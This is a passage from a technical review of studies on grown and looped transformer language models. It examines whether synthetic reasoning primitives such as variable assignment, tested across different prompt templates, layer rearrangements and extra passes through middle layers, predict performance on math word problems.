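On word problems, the training text mattered far more than how the model was built. Nemotron added 17 points to the conventional model's score, while growing the model without changing the text added less than one. FineMath nearly quadrupled the conventional model's word-problem score but did not raise its average on the primitives, though that average could hide gains and losses on individual tasks.

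For the grown models, FineMath raised the primitives average by 4.4 points (MIDAS) and 8.5 points (LIDAS), and Nemotron raised it by 10.0 and 10.6. The conventional model gained 5.7 points from Nemotron. Grown models seem to gain more from the same mathematical text, but these are single runs, and variation between pretraining runs could account for the differences in gains.

Earlier results help a little here. In 2025, Kapl and colleagues had also tried a cooldown with a heavier emphasis on OpenWebMath, and they did this for both pretraining runs of the small models. The averages on the primitives were:

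| Model | First run | Second run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 33.12% | 37.36% | +4.24 |
| MIDAS | 35.14% | 41.86% | +6.72 |
| LIDAS | 50.36% | 46.88% | −3.48 |

The conventional model's score changed by more than 4 points between runs here, although it had hardly changed with the standard text. Scores can therefore vary between runs for conventional models as well as grown ones. These three pairs of runs give a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, close to the earlier estimate of 3.4.

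LIDAS beat the conventional model by 17.2 points in one run and 9.5 in the other. The average lead is nearly four times its estimated uncertainty, which makes it more convincing than the 4.2-point lead with the standard text. Growing the model and using mathematical text may therefore work better together than either does alone.

In the small LIDAS model, OpenWebMath gave higher scores than Nemotron on the primitives (50.4% and 46.9% in the two runs, against 42.2%) but lower scores on word problems (12.3% and 10.5%, against 25.6%). The proportion of mathematical text may have differed between the two experiments, so these results don't establish which collection is better.

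At 1.7 billion parameters, Nemotron text helped more than growing on word problems but less on the primitives. The conventional model with Nemotron scored 33.0% on word problems and 39.2% on the primitives, while LIDAS with the standard text scored 18.2% and 48.0%. LIDAS with Nemotron did best on both, at 35.5% and 52.6%.

Better data, like fine-tuning, could bring out an existing ability or teach a new one. But the small models' cooldown covers about 30 billion tokens, so 20% is roughly 6 billion tokens of mathematics, compared with 64 short problems in the fine-tuning experiment. Six billion tokens is more than enough to teach something new, and the text surely contains many definitions and substitutions, which are good practice for variable assignment.

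### Reading the answer before the last layer

The other experiments examine the models' internals. If a conventional model computes its answer well before the last layer, the remaining layers may be a source of unused ability.

To see what a model would answer if it stopped early, Kapl and colleagues used a tuned lens. A model normally turns only the output of its last layer into scores for possible next tokens. The researchers trained a small adapter for each earlier layer, which translates that layer's output into the form that the final step expects:

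$$\text{scores}_\ell = U \cdot \text{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Here hₗ is the output of layer ℓ, and Aₗ and bₗ are the adapter's learned parameters. Norm and U are the model's own final steps and stay unchanged. The adapters were trained on ordinary educational web text, not on variable assignment.

On the math template, the conventional 1.7-billion-parameter model nearly reached its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24, while the accuracy of MIDAS and LIDAS kept rising through the last layer. In 2026, Kapl and colleagues found the same rise in two looped models. They take this, like the depth score, as a sign that these models use their later layers better.

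The LN-Scaling model is again the exception. It peaked even earlier than the conventional model, yet scored 71.9% on this template, above LIDAS at 68.8%. The grown models also depended on their late layers in Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, though they had little or no advantage there. Late computation seems to be a general property of grown models rather than a mechanism specific to looking up variables.

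The lens can miss an answer that the network has already computed. If an adapter can't read the answer at layer 12, the answer may be stored in a form that a linear translation misses, or it may be at another position in the text until a later attention layer moves it. So the curves show when an answer becomes easy to read at the final position, which may be later than when the model computes it.

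### Swapping and reversing layers

Kapl and colleagues also rearranged the layers of their trained models and measured how much accuracy fell. They either swapped two neighbouring groups of layers or reversed the order of four consecutive layers. For layers a, b, c and d, swapping pairs gives c d a b, and reversing gives d c b a.

Swapping two single layers did little harm to either the conventional or the grown models, except near the input. With larger groups, the conventional model's accuracy on the math template fell quickly, and swapping groups of eight in the middle reduced it to chance. The grown models lost relatively little with groups of up to four and stayed above chance with groups of eight.

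Reversals damaged the grown models much more than swaps did, especially when the reversed stretch crossed from one four-layer block into the next. The conventional model, however, tolerated reversals among its later layers fairly well.

The researchers conclude that grown models develop blocks that can be swapped as units but depend on the order of the layers inside them. A simpler explanation also fits the results. Swapping neighbouring groups may be harmless because the copied groups of four stay similar, so each layer lands where a similar one used to be. A reversal, by contrast, puts most layers where a different kind of layer belongs.

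In a looped model that repeats the same four layers six times, swapping two neighbouring groups of four layers would change nothing, but swapping two single layers does change the network. Kapl and colleagues found that swapping single layers badly hurt the fully looped model's accuracy on the math template. The looped version with separate layers at the bottom and top was about as robust as LIDAS and the conventional model.

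If reversing four layers of a trained network lowers its accuracy and nothing else has changed, the original order mattered in that network. This doesn't show that growing a model improves its scores by producing such blocks, because growing changes many things at once and the blocks could be a side effect. A better test would train grown models that differ in how similar their blocks remain, and check whether scores vary with that similarity.

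A drop in accuracy also doesn't show which step failed. The same rearrangements lowered Lambada scores too, though usually by less, so part of the damage was to general language processing. Every layer after the change also receives input unlike any it received in training. Finding the layers that carry a variable's value would require transplants like those of Wu, Geiger and Millière.

### Running a middle block again

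Kapl and colleagues raised accuracy with one rearrangement, running a block of four middle layers twice before continuing to the rest of the network. They did this at test time, without any training.

The extra pass raised the accuracy of grown models on copying real words by up to a factor of two. One repetition brought most of the improvement and two usually gave the best score, while further repetitions often lowered it. The effect was sometimes smaller on the other primitives. The conventional model rarely improved.

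This is the most direct evidence that a model can have an ability despite a low score, because the weights and the prompt stayed the same and the extra pass contained no information about the task. The grown 1.7-billion-parameter models originally scored about 25% (MIDAS) and 31% (LIDAS) on real words. Doubling either score would take it to about 50% or more, well above the 20% that a model could get by avoiding repeated words.

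Picking the best combination of starting layer and number of repetitions could explain only some of the gain. With 1,000 problems, the highest-scoring of 60 equally good settings would beat their average by about 3 or 4 points by chance, far too little to double a score.

Grown models' tolerance of an extra pass is to be expected, because a 24-layer grown model, unlike a conventional one, has already adjusted to newly copied middle layers five times during training. The large rise in accuracy is harder to explain. The experiment doesn't show whether the second pass finds the right word more often or only strengthens a weak preference for it.

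Re-running layers may also help ordinary models a little, even though they were not trained to loop. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports modest but consistent improvements on several benchmarks from doing this. It used interpolation to keep the repeated updates stable, which may be why it succeeded where the plain repetition usually failed.

A model can also learn to use the extra pass through a block. During the Nemotron cooldown, Kapl and colleagues trained their larger models to run one four-layer block twice, so each forward pass applied 28 layers instead of 24.

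| Model | Block run twice | Word problems | Primitives | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | None | 32.99% | 39.20% | 10.61% |
| | Third | 34.75% | 40.90% | 12.59% |
| | Fourth | 34.02% | 39.84% | 11.75% |
| LIDAS | None | 35.54% | 52.60% | 13.34% |
| | Third | 38.84% | 54.84% | 17.36% |
| | Fourth | 38.14% | 56.60% | 15.47% |

The conventional model's gains on the primitives are too small to distinguish from luck. LIDAS gained 2.2 and 4.0 points, which is more than the choice of test problems would explain, but a second training run might give a different result. The model that already looped its middle block gained 1.7 points from one more pass. All these gains are much smaller than the doubling on real-word copying, although they are averages over five tasks and the starting scores were higher.

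After this training, the conventional model also handled further repetitions better. On the basic template, three extra passes had noticeably lowered its accuracy before the training but could raise it slightly afterwards, though LIDAS still gained the most.

Cai and colleagues made a similar late change to an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model, adding their connection between tokens and then fine-tuning on mathematics. The model scored 39.9% on GSM8K, compared with 35.8% for the same model fine-tuned without the connection. Nobody has yet reported whether an extra pass or a late connection like this helps a pretrained model follow chains of depth 1 and 2 without fine-tuning on them. That experiment would be the clearest test of whether the ability is hidden or missing.

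## Whether the tasks measure reasoning: prompt templates and other benchmarks

In their 2025 paper on looped models, Saunshi and colleagues describe the reasoning primitives as "purely testing for reasoning skills". They base this partly on the argument, discussed earlier, that memorisation can't solve synthetic problems. But wording, prompt format and practice with the notation could still affect the scores.

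The rest of their case compares benchmarks by % Gap, the percentage by which looping closes the score gap between a plain shallow model and the 24-layer model. For the four models that looped all their layers, % Gap was 37% to 58% on closed-book questions, 56% to 72% on open-book questions, 77% to 282% on math word problems and 131% to 153% on the primitives. Among models with the same text-prediction loss, looping also helped on open-book questions and word problems, and most clearly on the primitives. The primitives therefore seem to be at the reasoning end of a scale that runs from memory to reasoning.

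If the tasks measure reasoning, rewording a problem without changing its logic should have little effect on scores. Models that do better on the primitives should also tend to do better on other reasoning tasks.

### The same lookup in three templates

The three templates for variable assignment contain the same assignments and ask for the same value. These are scores for single lookups, where guessing earns 20% (only the 2024 paper states the chain depth, but the other scores also point to 0):

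| Study | Model | Basic | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunshi and colleagues, 2024 | 1B conventional | 32.1% | 50.1% | 49.7% |
| | 1B MIDAS | 35.6% | 92.8% | 86.0% |
| Kapl and colleagues, 2025 | 1.7B conventional | 20.8% | 48.8% | 64.2% |
| | 1.7B LN-Scaling | 23.8% | 71.9% | 75.2% |
| | 1.7B LIDAS | 36.7% | 68.8% | 71.8% |
| *UpLoop*, 2026 | 760M conventional | 31.5% | 59.9% | 59.1% |
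| | 760M grown and looped | 28.0% | 82.8% | 87.5% |
| | 1.3B conventional | 30.0% | 58.1% | 66.6% |
| | 1.3B grown and looped | 39.6% | 91.1% | 91.2% |

Every model does worst on the basic template, by at least 17 points. The conventional 1.7-billion-parameter model appears to be guessing there, yet it gets nearly two thirds of the same lookups right in the code template.

Which model scores higher also depends on the template. LIDAS beats LN-Scaling by 12.9 points on the basic template, which is about six standard errors if each task has 1,000 problems. LN-Scaling is ahead by about 3 points on the other two templates, but each of those leads could be chance. In the 760-million-parameter pair, growing and looping added 23 points on the math template and 28 on the code template, but the basic score fell by 3.5. A researcher using only the basic template would have concluded that the method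 did not help with variable assignment.

A low basic score may well mean only that the model misinterpreted the prompt. If so, the score partly measures how well a model interprets an unusual prompt, which is the kind of difficulty the primitives were supposed to remove.

### What the blank and the arrow may do

Kapl and colleagues say that scores vary much more between these tasks than between language tasks, but they don't explain why. The explanation below is an untested hypothesis.

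The basic prompt ends with something like "k=\_\_\_. ->", and the copying prompt ends with the same blank and arrow. In both, an induction head that matches the last arrow to earlier arrows would find the answers to the solved examples. To find the correct answer, the lookup has to start a few tokens earlier, from k in the basic prompt or from the last word of the repeated stretch in the copying prompt.

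The simplified example in the main text of the 2024 paper doesn't have this difficulty. It ends with "y=", so a head that matched those two characters to their earlier occurrence would attend directly to the value.

Under multiple-choice scoring, most of the old answers aren't among the options, so retrieving them wouldn't often lead the model to a specific wrong choice. It also wouldn't make the model more likely to choose the right one, so its score would be near chance.

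The best evidence for the hypothesis is the way the tasks group together. These are chance-corrected scores for two of the models above:

| Task | Prompt ends with | 1.7B conventional | 1.3B grown and looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, random letters | Arrow | 7.6% | 12.9% |
| Copying, real words | Arrow | 15.1% | 19.4% |
| Variable assignment, basic | Arrow | 1.0% | 24.5% |
| Variable assignment, math | "Answer:" | 36.0% | 88.9% |
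| Variable assignment, code | "Answer:" | 55.3% | 89.0% |

Scores on the basic variable-assignment template resemble copying scores much more than they resemble scores on the other two versions of variable assignment. This suggests that the scores don't depend mainly on the skill being tested.

One objection to the hypothesis is that the math and code prompts end with "Answer:", which also appears five times earlier in the prompt, each time followed by an old answer. The hypothesis must therefore also assume that pretraining has taught the model what to do after "Answer:". Textbooks and web pages contain many questions followed by that label, and the right continuation depends on the question just before it. A blank followed by a full stop and an arrow must be much rarer, so the model may have little to rely on except induction.

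With that addition, the hypothesis is hard to distinguish from the simpler one that explaining the task in English helps. The math and code templates differ from the basic one in three ways at once: they include a statement of what the lines are, a question in words, and a different ending.

Pre-school math is an apparent counterexample, since its prompt also ends with a blank and an arrow, yet the conventional model of 2024 wrote the right expression 62% of the time, compared with 32.1% on the basic template. However, the model has to write a plus or minus sign first, so it is no longer working from the arrow when it reaches the numbers. In both printed examples, the expression also uses the variables in the order the prompt defines them, so a model could copy the signs from the expression and the numbers from the lines above it without matching any names.

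Researchers could test all this on existing models by changing one part of the prompt at a time:

- End the basic prompt at "k=". If the blank and arrow are the problem, the score should jump.
- Exchange the endings, so that the math template ends with an arrow and the basic template with "Answer:". If the English explanation is what matters, this should change little.
- Use a new symbol in place of the last arrow, so that it has no earlier occurrence to match.
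- Let the model generate freely, and count how often it writes an answer from one of the solved examples.

### Word pieces and practice with code

Tokenisation could explain some of the low copying scores, since a random word may take several tokens and an error in any of them makes the copy wrong. In *UpLoop*, the 1.3-billion-parameter models scored 5 to 6 points higher on real words than on random letters. But tokenisation doesn't explain the differences between templates well, because a line like r=17 is the same in all of them. A possible exception is "k=\_\_\_". If the tokenizer merges the equals sign with the underscores, the tokens no longer match the "k=" in the line that holds the value.

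Practice with code is another possible explanation. If it accounted for the gaps, the code template should have its largest advantage over the math template in models that trained on the most code:

| Conventional model | Code in the training text | Code score minus math score |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, 2024 | 17% from GitHub | −0.4 points |
| 1.7B, 2025 | 9% educational Python | +15.4 points |
| 760M, *UpLoop* | Educational web pages, no separate code collection | −0.8 points |
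| 1.3B, *UpLoop* | Educational web pages, no separate code collection | +8.5 points |

There is no such pattern. Educational web pages contain some program code, and seeing many lines of the form x=y may well help models with all three templates. But that doesn't explain why models do so badly when those lines appear in the basic template.

### When the primitives and word problems disagree

LN-Scaling, which only scales down the inputs to later layers, gives a simple test of whether scores on other benchmarks change in step with scores on the primitives. In Kapl and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models, it raised the average score on the primitives from 34.8% to 44.4%. But the average on math word problems fell from 13.8% to 11.0%, with lower scores on five of the six datasets.

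The fall is less certain than the rise. The published percentages imply that four of the six datasets have only 109 to 174 problems each, so the 2.8-point drop has a standard error of about 1.5 points. However, the gap was wider in the versions that finished training on more mathematical text:

| 1.7B model, mathematical cooldown | Word problems | Primitives |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 23.3% | 42.8% |
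| LN-Scaling | 17.8% | 50.6% |
| MIDAS | 24.0% | 55.5% |
| LIDAS | 24.6% | 53.0% |
| LN-Scaling and LIDAS | 24.0% | 56.3% |

All four alternatives beat the conventional model on the primitives by 8 to 14 points. On word problems, none is ahead by more than 1.3 points, and LN-Scaling is 5.4 behind.

Looping produced a larger disagreement in 2026. The table sets those results, from Kapl and colleagues, beside the ones that Saunshi and colleagues reported for the same arrangement of layers in 2025:

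| Model | 2025: primitives | 2025: word problems | 2026: primitives | 2026: word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 47.5% | 29.3% | 34.6% | 13.6% |
| 12 layers | 35.7% | 26.7% | 35.4% | 5.4% |
| 12 layers, run twice | 51.2% | 34.3% | 41.2% | 3.3% |

In 2025, the looped model beat the 24-layer model on both the primitives and the word problems. In 2026, it was 6.6 points ahead on the primitives but solved only a quarter as many word problems as the 24-layer model. Looping isn't the only cause of this mismatch, because the plain 12-layer model of 2026 matched the 24-layer model on the primitives but scored less than half as high on word problems.

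The two designs have the same width and the same number of layers and attention heads, so shape is an unlikely explanation. Three other differences could matter.

The averages cover different tasks. The 2025 average for the primitives leaves out copying and the basic template, the tasks that end with an arrow.

The scoring of word problems may also differ. The 2025 model solved twice as many, despite having fewer parameters and less training text. The Google group let a calculator redo the arithmetic in 2024 and may have done so again, although the 2025 description of these tests doesn't mention one. A calculator would explain the higher scores but probably not the reversal, because in 2024 the MIDAS model led by 11.2 points with a calculator and 7.1 points without one.

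The most likely cause of the reversal is that the looped model was poorly trained, since running the twelve layers twice also made text prediction worse in 2026. Poor training would explain the low word-problem score. Surprisingly, the model's score on the primitives still went up, so the primitives were a poor indicator of whatever had gone wrong.

Even in the 2025 results, the five looped models rank in nearly opposite orders on word problems and on the primitives, with a correlation of −0.90. The model with twelve distinct layers did best on word problems (34.3%) and worst on the primitives (51.2%), while the model with four did worst on word problems (24.8%) and best on the primitives (56.9%). The primitives scores are close together, so their exact order is weak evidence. But cutting the number of distinct layers lowered scores on word problems considerably and did not lower them on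 the primitives.

The results in *UpLoop* fit the claim better. At 1.3 billion parameters, the average score on the primitives rose from 39.4% to 54.2%, the score on word problems from 5.4% to 7.6%, and the score on open-book questions from 22.6 to 24.6. The score on closed-book questions fell from 15.4 to 14.4.

### Open-book questions

Open-book questions should be a fairer comparison than word problems because they mostly need no arithmetic. All five looped models of 2025 beat the 24-layer model on the primitives but did worse on open-book questions, averaging 26.2 to 32.3 against its 33.9. They did beat plain models with the same number of distinct layers.

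At 1.7 billion parameters, both of Kapl and colleagues' grown models beat the conventional model on four of the five open-book datasets. They lost heavily on the fifth, TyDiQA, where LIDAS scored 13.7 against the conventional model's 23.2. Because of that loss, the open-book averages (29.6 for the conventional model, 28.8 for MIDAS and 29.8 for LIDAS) seem to show no connection either.

That score is odd because LIDAS scored higher, 16.3, on the version of TyDiQA without the passage, even though the passage contains the answer. The most likely explanation is the form of its answers, since the score measures overlap with a reference answer and a long but correct reply loses marks. Without TyDiQA, the averages are 31.2 for the conventional model, 32.4 for MIDAS, 33.9 for LIDAS and 30.5 for LN-Scaling. On these four datasets, growing a model helped with both reading and the primitives, while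 LN-Scaling helped only with the primitives.

### Necessary but not sufficient

The primitives may still be useful despite these disagreements. A model may need to look up values to solve word problems and still fail at them for other reasons. If so, we would expect some models to have good lookup and poor word-problem scores, as the looped model of 2026 does, but none to score well on word problems without being able to look up values.

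The plain four-layer model of 2025 is close to a counterexample. It averaged 19.4% on the primitives, where chance is 20%, yet it solved 19.0% of the word problems that need a single operation. However, if a calculator does the arithmetic, a model could get up to a quarter of those problems right by taking the two numbers in the text and picking one of the four operations at random.

Word problems also have limits as a test of reasoning. On MultiArith, the dataset whose problems need several operations, every model in the 2025 looping study scored 3.5% or lower, as did every 1.7-billion-parameter model of Kapl and colleagues with the standard training text. The word-problem averages therefore mostly reflect one-step problems, just as the averages on the primitives mostly reflect single lookups, so neither reveals much about multi-step reasoning in models of this size.

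Another reply is that word problems also require knowledge and arithmetic, which growing and looping aren't expected to improve. This fits the looped model of 2026 fairly well, since its closed-book average was 15.3, compared with 18.6 for the 24-layer model. It fits LN-Scaling less well, because that model had the same closed-book average as the conventional one and nearly the same text-prediction loss. That leaves arithmetic as the main candidate, which Kapl and colleagues could test by giving both models a calculator.

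Saunshi and colleagues have an experiment that supports this reply. They generated school-style mathematics problems as bare symbolic definitions, with no English and with all arithmetic done modulo 7, so that every result is a number from 0 to 6. Guessing would earn about 14%. They trained small networks on about 4 million of these problems:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One layer, run once | 24.5% |
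| One layer, run twice | 52.3% |
| One layer, run four times | 69.9% |
| One layer, run eight times | 73.2% |
| Eight separate layers | 73.2% |

Looping one layer worked as well as using eight separate layers on problems without language, knowledge or large numbers. This makes it more plausible that part of solving ordinary word problems depends on network depth and needs few parameters. This result doesn't show that scores on the primitives measure that part in a pretrained model, because these networks were trained directly on the task.

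### What a valid diagnostic would have to predict

Researchers already have a cheap way to predict how well a model will do, its loss on held-out text. A score on the primitives is worth having if it adds something to that. The published averages are enough for a rough check, using the ten unregularised models of 2025 and the eight models with the 1.7-billion-parameter design from 2026. These are the correlations of each measure with the word-problem score:

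| Measure | 2025 models | 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| Primitives | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Open-book questions | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Closed-book questions | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Text-prediction loss | −0.88 | −0.77 |

The primitives have the weakest correlation in both columns, slightly weaker than even closed-book questions, which test memory. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a high correlation alone is not evidence that two tests measure the same skill.

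A partial correlation removes the part that loss already explains. If p stands for the primitives, w for word problems and l for loss, it is

$$r_{pw \cdot l} = \frac{r_{pw} - r_{pl}\,r_{wl}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{pl}^2)(1 - r_{wl}^2)}}$$

This gives 0.67 for the 2025 models and −0.11 for the 2026 models. Among the 2025 models, those that did better on the primitives than their loss would suggest also tended to do better on word problems, but there was no such tendency among the 2026 models. With so few models, the 95% intervals are very wide, from about 0 to 0.92 for 2025 and from −0.80 to 0.70 for 2026. The intervals also assume that the models are a random sample, although each group contains several close variants of one design. These data don't rule out that the primitives are useful, but the claim that they test only reasoning needs much stronger support.

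A good diagnostic should also rank models in the same order whichever template it uses. Its scores should correlate more strongly with scores on open-book questions than with scores on closed-book ones. For word problems in which one quantity depends on another, accuracy on two-link problems should be a better predictor of performance than accuracy on single lookups.

Predicting how a model will respond to further training is a harder test, and Kapl and colleagues provide a small example. Three of their 1.7-billion-parameter models finished training both with the standard text and with the extra Nemotron mathematics:

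| Model | Primitives, standard text | Word problems, standard text | Word problems, more mathematics | GSM8K, more mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 34.6% | 13.6% | 33.0% | 10.6% |
| Middle block looped | 39.9% | 6.9% | 27.0% | 6.5% |
| LIDAS | 48.0% | 18.2% | 35.5% | 13.3% |

Scores on the primitives correctly separate LIDAS from the other two models but wrongly rank the looped model above the conventional one. Scores on the ordinary word problems, though low, rank all three models correctly. Three models are too few to prove much, but anyone with a larger set of checkpoints could run the same comparison.

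Some researchers have trained models on synthetic tasks and looked for improvements on other tests. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that starting with abstract, rule-generated data improved later scores on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, two multiple-choice tests of science knowledge and common sense. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), training 3-billion-parameter models first on strings of interleaved brackets added about 3 points on both HellaSwag and Lambada in all three pairs of runs. Scores on RACE, a reading-comprehension exam, changed by between −0.6 and +0.6 points. These results show that synthetic practice can transfer to ordinary text, but the benefits may not appear on the tests that seem to require the practised skill.

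*Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) uses tasks much closer to the primitives and studies transfer to programming. Its training sources include copying sequences of up to 128 digits and tracing a variable through one, two or four assignments among distractors. A similar experiment with word problems would be especially informative if one group of models practised chained lookup and another practised an equally long task with no links to follow. If only the first group improved, and mainly on problems with several steps, that would be good evidence that variable assignment isolates an ability used in solving those problems.
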